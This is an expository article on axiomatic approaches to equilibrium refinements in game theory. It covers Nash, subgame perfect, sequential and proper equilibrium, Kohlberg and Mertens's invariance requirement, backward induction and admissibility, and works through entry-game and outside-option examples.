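# Axiomatic derivations of equilibrium refinements: Kohlberg and Mertens stability and the Govindan and Wilson axioms

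## Games in tree form, Nash equilibrium and the idea of a refinement

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and some of these rest on behaviour that no sensible player would go through with. From 1965 onwards, game theorists proposed stricter concepts, called refinements, that keep some Nash equilibria and reject the rest. Most of the early refinements were each based on one particular line of reasoning. In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed instead to settle first what properties a good refinement ought to have, and then to look for concepts that have them. Mertens, and after him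 Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson, pursued that plan over the following decades.

### Trees, plans and tables

A small game illustrates the definitions. An entrant decides whether to open a shop in a town that already has a chain store. If the entrant stays out, it gets a payoff of 1 and the store gets 3. If it enters, the store either fights, leaving both with 0, or acquiesces, giving the entrant 3 and itself 1. The payoffs come from van Damme's survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), and the game closely resembles one that Reinhard Selten used in 1965.

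The *game tree* (also called the *extensive form*) of this game starts at a single point, the root, where the entrant moves. One branch, Out, leads to an end point. The other, Enter, leads to a point where the store moves, with two branches that each lead to another end point. Each end point has one payoff for each player. The payoffs are numbers scaled so that a player facing uncertainty prefers whatever gives the higher expected payoff. Some trees also contain points where chance moves, with fixed probabilities.

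Players do not always know where in the tree they are. An *information set* is a group of one player's decision points that the player cannot tell apart when moving. The same moves must be available at every point in the group, since otherwise the player could tell the points apart by looking at the available moves. In the entry game the store sees that the entrant has come in, so its information set contains just one point. A tree has *perfect recall* if no player forgets what they knew or which moves they made. Everything that follows concerns finite trees with perfect recall.

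A *pure strategy* names one move at each of a player's information sets, including those that the player does not expect play to reach. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A *behaviour strategy* assigns a separate probability distribution over moves to each information set.

Suppose the entrant can enter in the north or the south of the town, and the store observes which. Under a mixed strategy, the store might toss one coin in advance to decide whether to fight in both places or acquiesce in both. Under a behaviour strategy, it might wait and toss a coin wherever entry happens. The first plan links the northern reply to the southern one and the second does not, but only one reply can ever take place, so both plans lead to each end point with the same probability whatever the entrant does. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, in any game with perfect recall,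 every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy and vice versa, so an author can use whichever is more convenient.

The *normal form* of a game lists every combination of pure strategies in a table and gives the payoffs for each. For the entry game, with the entrant's payoff first, it looks like this:

| | Fight | Acquiesce |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Enter** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

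The top row has the same payoffs twice because the store's plan makes no difference when the entrant stays out.

### Nash equilibrium and the empty threat

A strategy is a *best reply* to the strategies of the others if no other strategy gives the player a higher expected payoff against them. Write *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s expected payoff, *s*ᵢ for that player's strategy and *s*₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else. A strategy profile *s* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *t*ᵢ,

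*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ).

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such profile if players may use mixed strategies. Without mixed strategies, an equilibrium may not exist. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

Van Damme gives the usual reason for caring about this condition. Suppose a theory of rational play recommends a strategy to each player, and the players know the theory. If some player could gain by ignoring the recommendation, the theory would defeat itself. So a *self-enforcing* recommendation, one that players will follow without outside enforcement, has to be a Nash equilibrium. The entry game shows that this necessary condition is not sufficient.

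Let *f* be the probability with which the store plans to fight. Entering gives the entrant 3(1 − *f*) and staying out gives it 1, so Out is a best reply exactly when *f* is at least 2/3. If the entrant stays out, the store never acts on its plan, so any plan is a best reply. So Out with any *f* of 2/3 or more is a Nash equilibrium. If the entrant enters with positive probability, the store's only best reply is to acquiesce, and the entrant's best reply to that is to enter for certain. The only other equilibrium is therefore Enter and Acquiesce.

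The equilibria with Out depend on the store's threat to fight. If the entrant came in, the store would get 0 from fighting and 1 from acquiescing, and it cannot commit to fighting in advance. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, credit Selten with the insight behind the example, which is that two players can hold irrational expectations that make each other's choices look rational. Here the entrant chooses Out because it expects a fight, and the store can plan to fight without lowering its payoff because it expects the entrant to stay out.

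Selten's answer was *subgame perfection*. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision point, contains everything that can follow, and does not cut through any information set. An equilibrium of the whole game is subgame perfect if the strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play is not expected to reach. One finds such equilibria by working back from the ends of the tree, replacing each subgame with the payoffs of one of its equilibria. In the entry game, the store's decision is a subgame, and its only equilibrium is to acquiesce. The entrant therefore gets 3 from entering and 1 from staying out, so it enters. Every finite game tree has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium.

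Selten himself raised a doubt about subgame perfection in 1978, using the example of a chain store that plays the entry game in a series of towns, against a new entrant each time, with everyone watching the earlier results. Subgame perfection predicts entry and acquiescence in every town. Most people feel that the store would fight the first few entrants to scare off the others, and many who accept the logic of the backward argument still say they would not play that way. Later authors showed that a tiny probability that the store likes fighting is enough to make early fighting rational, which suggests that part of the problem is in the model. But the method itself also assumes that players keep expecting rational behaviour from someone however often that person has departed from the predicted play.

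A refinement discards equilibria that would not be self-enforcing agreements between rational players. Choosing among the remaining equilibria is a separate task, known as equilibrium selection. Suppose two players move simultaneously, and each gets 10 if they coordinate on one pair of moves, 1 if they coordinate on another, and 0 otherwise. The second pair gives each player less than the first, but if both expect it, neither can gain by deviating. Hillas and Kohlberg accept it as self-enforcing, so a refinement need not discard it.

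### Beliefs and trembles

Subgame perfection can fail to rule out empty threats when information sets contain more than one point. Suppose the entrant has two ways of entering that the store cannot tell apart, and acquiescing is better for the store against both. The threat to fight is still empty. But the store's decision no longer starts a subgame, because its information set has two points, so the equilibrium with the empty threat is subgame perfect.

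Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, dealt with this by adding beliefs. A *sequential equilibrium* consists of a strategy profile and, for every information set, a probability distribution over the points in it. At each information set, the player's strategy must be optimal for the rest of the game, given those beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies. At information sets reached with positive probability, they must follow from the strategies by conditional probability. At all other information sets, they must be the limit of the beliefs derived from strategies that give every move positive probability, as those strategies converge to the equilibrium strategies.

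Such a small forced probability is called a *tremble*. One can read it as a mistake in carrying out the intended move, or as the other players' slight doubt about what someone will do. On either reading, every move has some chance of happening, so play can reach every information set, and no player can ignore the consequences of a plan on the ground that it will never come into effect.

Selten had already used trembles in 1975, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he also gave subgame perfection its present name. A profile of behaviour strategies is a *perfect equilibrium* if it is the limit of a sequence of profiles that each give every move positive probability, and if each move it uses is optimal against every profile in that sequence. One such sequence is enough, and requiring the profile to survive every pattern of trembles would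 be a much harder test.

Sequential equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be optimal only in the limit as the trembles vanish, while perfect equilibrium requires it to be optimal along the way as well. If the entrant and the store had to choose simultaneously, Out and Fight would be a sequential equilibrium, since the store is indifferent when the entrant stays out. It would not be perfect, because any chance of entry makes acquiescing strictly better. Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. For almost all payoffs, the perfect and sequential equilibria coincide. Pimienta and Shen's *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* extends this result to quasi-perfect equilibrium, a variant in which players allow for the trembles of others but ignore their own future ones.

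### Components, outcomes and generic payoffs

In the entry game, the equilibria in which the entrant plays Out form a continuous stretch, one for each *f* from 2/3 to 1. A *component* is a maximal connected set of Nash equilibria, meaning that a continuous path of equilibria within the set joins any two of its members and no larger set of equilibria has this property. The entry game has two components, the stretch with Out and the single equilibrium with Enter and Acquiesce. Every finite game has finitely many components.

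The *outcome* of a strategy profile is the probability distribution it produces over the end points of the tree. All the equilibria in the Out stretch have the same outcome, since the entrant stays out for certain and the store's plan never comes into play. In general, Kreps and Wilson proved that for any given tree, and for almost all payoffs at its end points, there are only finitely many Nash equilibrium outcomes. The probability of reaching an end point is a product of the probabilities of the moves leading to it, so the outcome changes continuously as the strategies change. Since the outcome can take only finitely many values in equilibrium, it must be the same throughout each component.

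*Generic payoffs* are those outside a set of exceptional cases. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, define this set as having lower dimension than the space of all payoffs, which makes it negligible, like a line in a plane. For example, raising the entrant's payoff from staying out to 3, the same as its payoff from unopposed entry, creates an exceptional case. When the store acquiesces, the entrant is now indifferent and may mix between Out and Enter in any proportion. Each proportion gives an equilibrium with a different outcome, and all of these equilibria lie in one component. Changing the payoff from staying out to 2.99 or 3.01 breaks the tie and eliminates this continuum of outcomes.

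Here "generic" refers to the payoffs in the tree, not the entries in the table. The table for the entry game repeats the pair (1, 3), so most small changes to its eight numbers produce a table that no longer describes the same tree. The economist John Harsanyi showed that almost all tables, taken as games in their own right, have a finite and odd number of equilibria. A generic tree, however, can have an even number of equilibrium outcomes. The entry game has two, and it still has two when the payoffs in its tree change slightly.

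### The outside-option game

The questions that divide the refinements show up in a slightly larger example, the outside-option game. Player I has three moves. T ends the game and gives both players 2. After M or B, Player II moves, knowing that I did not choose T but unable to tell M from B, and chooses L or R. The payoffs, Player I's first, are:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
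| **M** | 3, 3 | *x*, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The size of the parameter *x* determines whether redrawing the tree with an extra move for Player I changes the prediction. For now let *x* = 0.

If player II plays L with probability *q*, player I gets 2 from T, 3*q* from M and 1 − *q* from B. Since 1 − *q* is at most 1, B is always worse than T, so player I never plays B in a Nash equilibrium.

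If Player I plays M with positive probability, then Player II must be responding to M whenever II gets to move. Player II gets 3 from L and 0 from R, so II plays L for certain. Against L, M gives Player I 3, which is more than 2, so I plays M for certain. The only equilibrium in this case is therefore (M, L), with payoffs of 3 each.

If I never plays M, then I plays T, and II's plan has no effect on II's own payoff. T is a best reply when 3*q* ≤ 2, so T with any *q* from 0 to 2/3 is an equilibrium. These equilibria form a component with a single outcome, in which the game ends at once with 2 each. Pahl and Pimienta (2024), in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, analyse a very similar game with the same pattern. It has one equilibrium in which the first player goes in and gets 3, and a component in which that player stays out because the second player chooses, with probability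 at least 1/3, the reply that deters entry.

Both players prefer (M, L) to T, but that alone does not rule out T, as the coordination game with payoffs of 10 and 1 showed. The question is whether T depends on something like the store's empty threat. Subgame perfection cannot settle this, because II's information set contains two points, so the game has no subgame apart from itself and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

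Sequential equilibrium does test II's plan. Let *b* be the probability that II assigns to B when called to move. II's expected payoff is 3(1 − *b*) from L and *b* from R, so R is optimal when *b* ≥ 3/4. If II holds such a belief, II is right to play R, and I is right to choose T.

The definition of sequential equilibrium allows II to hold this belief. Suppose Player I trembles, playing M with probability ε and B with probability 4ε, where ε is small. When called to move, II then assigns B a probability of 4/5, however small ε becomes. The belief therefore satisfies the consistency condition, and (T, R) with this belief is a sequential equilibrium. It is also a perfect equilibrium, because R gives II strictly more than L against these trembles, and T is I's best move against a II who plays L only by rare mistake. The same is true of the rest of the component, because II is indifferent between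 L and R when *b* is exactly 3/4, and any *q* up to 2/3 is then compatible with T.

All three refinements therefore keep T, but this relies on a belief that may seem strange, since B can never give Player I more than 1 and Player I has just turned down a certain 2. Fighting an entrant is bad for the store whatever the store believes, whereas playing R is bad for Player II only if Player II ought to believe something else. None of the definitions so far takes into account why a player would have made an unexpected move.

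### Two ways of refining

One response is to write another definition, for example by adding a clause to sequential equilibrium that forbids beliefs of this kind, checking that this eliminates the bad equilibrium, and repeating the process when another problematic example appears. Refinements developed in much this way, and Govindan and Wilson describe the concepts that came before 1986 as ad hoc, each made to capture one kind of reasoning. A direct definition is explicit, and one can usually work out what it implies in a given game. But when two definitions disagree, it is hard to choose between them, because each is supported by its own examples, and a definition that handles one example well may fail a requirement that nobody had in mind when writing it.

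The alternative is to begin with the requirements. In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) asked which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing and listed conditions that seemed necessary. These included backward induction, the removal of dominated strategies, and invariance, which means that the solution should not depend on how one presents the game. They thought such conditions should ultimately come from axioms like those that govern the decisions of a single rational person. If one could show that every rule satisfying the axioms selects certain equilibria and excludes others, people could debate the axioms instead of the definitions, and axioms are easier to state and to judge one at a time.

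A list of properties and a concept that satisfies them do not amount to an axiomatic derivation, because quite different concepts might satisfy the same list. Kohlberg and Mertens regarded a full derivation as the ideal, but wrote that they did not yet "feel ready" to attempt it. They instead defined their concept, stability, directly and then checked it against the list. It met most of the requirements and failed some.

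## Invariance: when two game trees are the same game

Subgame perfection, sequential equilibrium and perfect equilibrium all test each player's strategy at the decision points of a given game tree. But one can usually draw the same situation as several trees, and an equilibrium may pass the test in one and fail it in another. Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution concept that gives the same solutions for all of these trees, so their condition, *invariance*, requires the solutions of a game to depend only on its reduced normal form.

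A pure strategy is *redundant* if some mixture of the same player's other strategies gives every player the same payoffs, whatever the others do. The *reduced normal form* is the table left after deleting redundant strategies one at a time until none remain. The simplest redundant strategies are duplicates. If a player can end the game at once or continue and perhaps move again later, the plans "end it now, and go left later" and "end it now, and go right later" have identical rows in the table. Other redundant strategies have rows that are weighted averages of several other rows but identical to none of them.

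Let G′ be a game formed by adding redundant strategies to G. Any mixed strategy in G′ becomes an equivalent one in G when we replace each added strategy with the mixture it copies. A solution concept is invariant if the solutions of G are always exactly the translations of the solutions of G′. Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, describe this as immunity to treating a mixed strategy as an additional pure strategy, and call the differences it excludes "presentation effects".

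### Redrawing a tree

Invariance is a condition on payoff tables, but it is easier to judge by looking at trees. Two trees are equivalent if their tables coincide after duplicate strategies are merged. Thompson's *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* (1952) gives four simple transformations that can turn any tree into any equivalent one. Norman Dalkey published related work in 1953.

*Coalescing moves* combines two successive choices by one player into a single choice, provided the player learns nothing in between. For example, a traveller who first chooses between train and car, and then, if driving, between the coast road and the inland road, could instead choose once among the train, the coast road and the inland road.

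*Inflation and deflation* concern what players remember of their own moves. Suppose a player goes left or right and later moves again at an information set that contains points from both sides. A plan that starts with left can reach only the points on the left, so a player who follows a plan gains nothing from telling the two sides apart. Inflation splits the information set into its left and right parts, and deflation merges them again.

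*Adding a superfluous move* means inserting a choice that doesn't affect anyone's payoff. In the entry game, we could have the store choose between Fight and Acquiesce even after the entrant stays out, with the same payoffs either way, and put this new decision point in the same information set as the one after Enter. The store then chooses without knowing whether the entrant has come in, which makes the game simultaneous. (Out, Fight) is a sequential equilibrium of this version but not of the original tree.

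*Interchanging moves* reverses the order of two moves when neither player observes the other's. One move has to come first in the tree, but the order doesn't affect what either player knows when choosing.

Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argued that one of these transformations, inflation and deflation, changes the strategic features of a game. Deflation can make a player forget their own moves, which violates perfect recall. They also showed that this transformation is unnecessary, because two of the others and a modified version of the third are enough to take any finite tree with perfect recall to its reduced normal form.

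Thompson's transformations remove duplicate strategies but not strategies that are equivalent to a mixture of others. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore added two more transformations. One replaces a chance move at the end of the tree with an end point that has the expected payoffs. The other adds a move that is a lottery between moves the player already has. The lottery rule is the more controversial of the two, and the outside-option game shows how much depends on it.

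### The outside-option game redrawn

In that game, T gives both players 2. M yields (3, 3) against L and (*x*, 0) against R, while B yields (0, 0) against L and (1, 1) against R.

The first case is *x* between 1 and 2, say *x* = 1.5. If II plays L with probability *q*, I's expected payoff from M is 3*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*) = 1.5 + 1.5*q*. This is at most 2 as long as *q* is at most 1/3, so T is then a best reply. II's payoffs do not depend on *x*, so the belief that justified R for *x* = 0 also justifies it here, and T is a sequential equilibrium outcome of the tree with three moves.

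If we undo the coalescing, Player I first chooses between T and going in, and after going in chooses between M and B. Player II still cannot tell M from B. The part of the tree that starts at I's second choice is now a subgame, and in it M is better for I than B whatever II does (3 against 0 if II plays L, and 1.5 against 1 if II plays R). So in any equilibrium of the subgame I plays M and II replies with L, which makes going in worth 3 to I, while T gives only 2. In the only sequential equilibrium, both players get 3, although Player I has the same options as before and Player II has the same information.

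When *x* = 0, player I gets 0 from M against R, so even after the move is split, the subgame has a second pure equilibrium, (B, R), in which player I gets 1. Player I will choose T when expecting 1 from going in, so T remains a sequential equilibrium outcome.

Kohlberg and Mertens then used the lottery. Give Player I a further move, Z, which ends the game as T does with probability *w*, and otherwise leads to the same place as M. Against L it gives each player 2*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − *w*. Against R it gives each player 2*w* + 0(1 − *w*) = 2*w*. Since I could always have tossed a suitably weighted coin between T and M, Z is redundant. For *w* = 3/4, the subgame after going in looks like this:

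| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **M** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Z** | 2.25, 2.25 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Z strictly dominates B, as it does whenever *w* is greater than 1/2, so Player I never plays B. Player II then does better with L than with R against both M and Z, and Player I's best reply to L is M. The subgame now has only one equilibrium, (M, L), which gives each player 3 and again rules out T.

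The derivation has two steps. The first adds Z to the original list of three moves, but Z only names a coin toss that I could have made anyway. The second separates T from the rest of the list, as in the case of *x* = 1.5. Anyone who wants to keep T for *x* = 0 has to reject one of these steps.

### Proper equilibrium and Proposition 0

Checking every possible tree would be hopeless, so it would help to have a test on the table that guarantees good behaviour in all of them. Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium*, from 1978, comes close. It adds to the idea of trembles the assumption that players make costly mistakes much less often than cheaper ones. Take a profile σ that gives every pure strategy positive probability, and a small positive number ε. The profile is *ε-proper* if, whenever a pure strategy *s* does strictly worse against the others than another pure strategy *s*′ of the same player,

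σ(*s*) ≤ ε · σ(*s*′).

A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. Myerson proved that every finite game has one.

Van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a table is quasi-perfect in every tree with that table as its normal form. Hillas (1996) writes in *Perfect and Proper Equilibria* that Kohlberg and Mertens proved essentially the same result at around the same time, but for sequential rather than quasi-perfect equilibrium. It is Proposition 0 in their paper.

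In an ε-proper profile every strategy has positive probability, so play reaches every information set with positive probability, and conditional probability determines the beliefs there. Suppose that at some information set one continuation is strictly worse than another, given the beliefs in the limit. Take any pure strategy that can reach the information set and then uses the worse continuation, and compare it with the strategy that is the same everywhere else but uses the better one. Their payoffs differ only if play reaches that information set, which the others' trembles make possible, so for small ε the second strategy is strictly better. The player must then use the first strategy at most ε times as often as the second. As ε goes to zero, so does the probability that the player chooses the worse continuation at that information set. This holds at every information set of every tree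 with that table, so the limit is sequentially optimal in all of them.

In the outside-option game with *x* = 1.5, M always gives I more than B, so in an ε-proper profile B is at most ε times as likely as M. If II gets to move, she is therefore almost sure that I chose M and plays L, so T cannot be I's best reply. The test on the three-row table gives the same answer as the split tree. With *x* = 0, however, (T, R) is proper. Against R, B gives I 1 and M gives 0, so M is the worse mistake and must be much less likely than B. II therefore expects B, and R is her best reply.

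Once Z is added, it strictly dominates B when *w* is above 1/2, so B has at most ε times the probability of Z. With probability 1 − *w* the lottery leads to the same place as M, so when II moves, B is at most ε/(1 − *w*) times as likely as M. That ratio goes to zero with ε, so II plays L and T is no longer proper. A proper equilibrium is sequential in every tree with the same normal form, but it need not be sequential in every tree with the same *reduced* normal form. Govindan and Wilson cite this gap in explaining why invariance adds something to properness.

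Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1997), in *How Proper is Sequential Equilibrium?*, state that a profile is proper if and only if it is quasi-perfect in every tree with that normal form. Hillas and Kohlberg make clear that quasi-perfection in every tree implies properness only if the same sequence of trembles supports the equilibrium in all the trees. The implication fails if each tree may have its own trembles, and they give a table with four rows and five columns as a counterexample. To show that the equilibrium is not proper, one needs the fact that Player II's strategy Y is a worse mistake than both W and X, but no tree forces both comparisons. For example, if II prefers X to W, and first decides whether to play W and then chooses between X and Y, II may play W by mistake less often than Y.

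### Why the presentation should not matter

The argument for invariance begins with one person's choice. A rational choice among several options should not depend on whether the options come in one list or in two stages, or on whether the description includes a coin toss that the person could have made anyway. This is a claim about rationality. In practice, people do respond to how options are described, and laboratory experiments have tested how much they do so in games.

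The next premise extends this to several players. Hillas and Kohlberg observe that a player whose beliefs about the others are fixed faces an ordinary individual decision problem. Suppose that every player, whatever their beliefs, has the same rational choices in two games. Then any combination of choices and beliefs that gives nobody a reason to deviate in one game also gives nobody a reason to deviate in the other, so a recommendation that is self-enforcing in one must be self-enforcing in both.

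The remaining premise justifies moving from the game tree to the normal form. Suppose a strategist cannot be present and must give agents complete instructions before the game starts. Any consideration that would lead the strategist to make a particular choice later is available in advance and affects the incentives in the same way. Quesada (2001), in *The normal form is not sufficient*, notes that Myerson attributes the traditional defence of the normal form to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

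Govindan and Wilson use an example from Hillas to show why this matters to such a strategist. A fair coin decides between two situations, and Player R, who sees the result, can take a safe payoff of 4 or continue. If R continues, Player C chooses *a*, *b* or *c* without knowing how the coin fell. In the first situation these choices give payoffs of (6, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6), with R's payoff listed first, and in the second they give (2, 6), (6, 4) and (2, 0). There is a sequential equilibrium in which R always takes the safe 4 because C plans to play *c*. C's plan is optimal if, when R continues, C believes the first situation has a probability of at least 2/3.

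Now suppose R decides before the toss whether to play safe in both situations, and chooses among the other three plans only if not. This changes the order of R's planning without adding a lottery, and R has the same plans as before. But the choice among the other three plans is now part of a subgame whose only equilibrium has R continue in both situations and C play *b*, which gives R 6. Playing safe in both situations is therefore no longer part of any subgame perfect equilibrium.

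Mertens (2004), in *Ordinality in non cooperative games*, fully worked out the premise about individual incentives. He began with an abstract definition of *ordinality*, the idea that only the players' rational choices should matter, then found a simple characterisation and used it to check existing solution concepts. In Hillas and Kohlberg's account, two games are equivalent if the players have the same pure strategies and the same best replies whenever the others give all their strategies positive probability. Relabelling strategies, or adding or deleting redundant ones, also leaves a game equivalent to the original.

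Requiring solutions to depend only on players' best replies goes further than invariance, since payoffs themselves may change. Suppose two players get 9 each if they choose T and L, and 8 each if they choose B and R. If they fail to match, the one who chose B or R gets 7 and the other gets 0. Now subtract 7 from Player I's payoff whenever II plays L, and 7 from II's payoff whenever I plays T. Neither player can influence the amount they lose, so their best replies stay the same. But the payoffs are now 2 each for T and L, 8 each for B and R, and 0 otherwise, so T and L has gone from the better equilibrium for both players to the worse one. If only incentives determine what is self-enforcing, the two games must have the same solutions, and B and R cannot be rejected in the first game because 8 is less than 9. Hillas and Kohlberg do not claim that the equilibrium people actually play has to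 be the same in both games.

### Does the table lose something?

Perea notes in *Transformations of Games* that invariance to a transformation is desirable if one believes the transformation leaves a game's strategic features unchanged. Selten did not believe that converting a tree to a table leaves them unchanged. A tree shows what a player would know and could still do after an unexpected move, while a table shows only complete plans and their payoffs. Kreps and Wilson also made the tree essential, because they assigned beliefs to information sets, which a table does not have.

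Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a game that illustrates the worry. Player I can stop, which gives (5, 4), or go in and then play U or D while player II simultaneously plays L, C or R. U yields (8, 5), (0, 0) and (6, 3) against the three replies, and D yields (0, 0), (7, 6) and (6, 3). Every equilibrium of the subgame gives player I at least 6, so by backward induction player I goes in. In the table, though, stopping is a best reply if player II plans to play L and C with equal probability, because going in is then worth at most 4. No pure strategy in the table dominates another. On Selten's view the tree and the table are different games, and stopping may be self-enforcing in the table even though it is not in the tree.

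But the table is enough to reject stopping. Suppose I trembles, and let *p* be the probability of U given that I goes in. II gets 5*p* from L, 6(1 − *p*) from C and 3 from R. L and C are equally good only when *p* is 6/11, and then each gives about 2.73, less than R gives. So II will never mix L and C, and going in is worth at least 6 to I against any other plan that is optimal for II given the trembles. Stopping is therefore not a proper equilibrium of the table, as we would expect from Proposition 0.

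Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1993), in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, gave a more systematic reply. They identified a property of information sets and subgames, *strategic independence*, that the reduced normal form preserves, and used it to define information sets and subgames directly in a table. Roughly, a player has a normal-form information set when the player can make some decision as if they knew that the others had chosen from a particular subset of their strategies. In the entry game, Fight and Acquiesce give identical payoffs against Out, so the store can choose between them as if it knew that the entrant had come in, which the table alone shows. These definitions let them apply versions of subgame perfection, sequential equilibrium and forward induction to the reduced normal form alone, and they showed that the results correspond closely to those in trees.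 In *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (1994), they found the condition under which a table has a single tree that gives players all the knowledge such decisions presuppose. Some tables have no such tree.

A more persistent disagreement concerns mistakes. John Harsanyi and Selten attached the same small probability of error to every move, which makes the presentation of the game matter. In the outside-option game, if player I means to play T and slips to M and B equally often, player II assigns each a probability of 1/2 when called to move, and prefers L, which gives 1.5 against 0.5. If the tree lists B as four separate but identical moves, B becomes four times as likely as M, and player II prefers R, which gives 0.8 against 0.6. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that if such errors are real, they belong in the description of the game as chance moves with their own probabilities. One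 can then apply invariance to that larger game, in which copying a move no longer creates additional errors. This seems right to me as far as presentation goes, but someone who thinks that rationality makes no sense without some background irrationality still has a different starting point.

One can also accept the merging of duplicates and still object to the lottery. In the redrawn tree, Player I can choose Z after turning T down, and Z may still end the game as T would have. The original tree gave Player I no such second chance, so Z looks like a new opportunity rather than a new description. The reply is that Player I could have arranged everything Z offers before the first move, and that a player who plans ahead is indifferent about when the coin is tossed. Hillas and Kohlberg add that it is hard to see how one could prevent players from randomising, or even what preventing them would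 mean. The objection still has some force for anyone who thinks players decide afresh at each point, since the reply assumes a player who plans everything in advance.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms* leaves payoffs out and fills each cell of the table with the path that play takes through the tree. In its example, Player 1 stops or continues, then Player 2 does, then Player 1 does again. Merging duplicate plans leaves three for Player 1, two for Player 2 and four possible paths. No tree has exactly this table. With three and two plans, each player could have only one decision point. If Player 1 moved first, two of the three plans would lead to a fixed path whatever Player 2 did, but only one does. If Player 2 moved first, one of Player 2's plans would lead to a fixed path, but neither does. Recovering the tree therefore requires knowing how the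 table was reduced. The example shows that a tie in a table may come from the structure of the tree or from a coincidence of payoffs, and that one cannot tell which from the table alone. It does not show that equivalent trees deserve different solutions, because with payoffs one can always draw a tree in which everyone moves simultaneously.

Theories of learning and of limited reasoning give up invariance more readily. The philosophical paper *On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* argues that tables do not in general represent trees adequately, because learning and evolutionary processes behave differently on the two. In cognitive hierarchy models, players reason to different depths, and the least sophisticated choose at random. A player who picks at random from T, M and B chooses T a third of the time, but one who first picks at random between T and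 going in chooses T half the time. Lin and Palfrey find that a cognitive hierarchy model for sequential games is not invariant to the reduced normal form, and Battigalli examines and qualifies this finding in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*. Neither case contradicts the argument for invariance, which concerns players who work out a complete plan and easily see that two lists contain the same options.

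## Backward induction, undominated strategies, and why a solution must be a set

Invariance determines which games should have the same solutions, but not what those solutions are. Nash equilibrium satisfies invariance but still allows the store's empty threat to fight. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore added two requirements about rational behaviour from earlier work, backward induction and the rule that nobody uses a dominated strategy. Both requirements lead to contradictions if every game's solution must be a single equilibrium.

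### What backward induction asks of the players

When one person makes all the moves, backward induction means choosing a plan that is optimal from every point onwards. With several players, it involves several separate requirements, and Kohlberg and Mertens did not accept all of them.

Backward induction requires each player's plan to be optimal for the rest of the game at every information set, even those nobody expects to reach. Sequential equilibrium makes this requirement precise, and Kohlberg and Mertens kept it. The requirement implies that the players' plans form an equilibrium in every subgame.

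A stronger demand is that a subgame should have exactly the same solutions inside a larger game as it would have on its own. We could then solve the subgame first, pick any of its solutions and work backwards from there. Kohlberg and Mertens rejected this demand because the moves leading to a subgame can reveal what a player intends to do in it, which is the idea behind forward induction.

Backward induction also has players expect rational behaviour from someone who has just behaved irrationally. Suppose Player I can stop at once, which gives both players 3, or continue. If Player I continues, Player II can stop, which gives both 1, or hand the move back to Player I, who then picks either 0 for both or 2 for both. Working backwards, Player I would pick 2, so Player II should hand the move back, and Player I should stop at once because 3 is more than 2. But continuing gives Player I at most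 2, so Player II gets to move only if Player I has given up at least 1. Player II may then doubt that Player I will pick 2, and stopping is better for Player II if Player II thinks the probability of that choice is below 1/2. Kaushik Basu, Ken Binmore and Philip Reny criticised backward induction along these lines.

In this game the doubt does not change the outcome, since a rational Player I stops whatever II plans. A solution can therefore leave II's plan open. Kohlberg and Mertens required only that a solution *contain* a backward induction equilibrium, so the solution may also contain equilibria in which II would stop.

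### Admissibility

A strategy is *weakly dominated* if the same player has another strategy, possibly mixed, whose payoff is at least as high against every combination of the others' strategies and higher against at least one. It is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy, possibly mixed, has a higher payoff against every combination. An *admissible* strategy is one that is not weakly dominated.

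Maximising expected payoff excludes strictly dominated strategies but not all weakly dominated ones, because a player may be certain that the others will avoid the cases where a weakly dominated strategy does worse. The argument for admissibility is that switching to the dominating strategy never lowers the player's payoff, and raises it if the player is even slightly wrong about the others. Kohlberg and Mertens accepted admissibility as a basic postulate of one-person decision theory, which commits them to the view that strategies that everyone gives probability zero still matter for breaking ties.

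They also derived admissibility from invariance and the rule that nobody makes a strictly dominated move. In the table of the entry game, for example, Fight is only weakly dominated. But the same table also represents the tree in which the store moves after seeing the entrant come in, and in that tree fighting is a strictly dominated move. If the solution of the tree excludes Fight, invariance excludes it from the simultaneous game as well.

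The construction extends to other games. Suppose a player's strategy *t* weakly dominates *s*. If *t* is a mixture, invariance lets us add it to the table as a pure strategy. Now consider a tree in which the player first decides whether to use one of these two strategies or something else, and the others choose without observing this. If the others' choices make *s* and *t* equally good, the game ends. If they make *t* better, the player learns this and only then chooses between *s* and *t*. Now *s* is worse whatever exactly the others have done, so a rational player does not choose it. The tree has the same reduced normal form as the original table, so the original game's solution must also exclude *s*.

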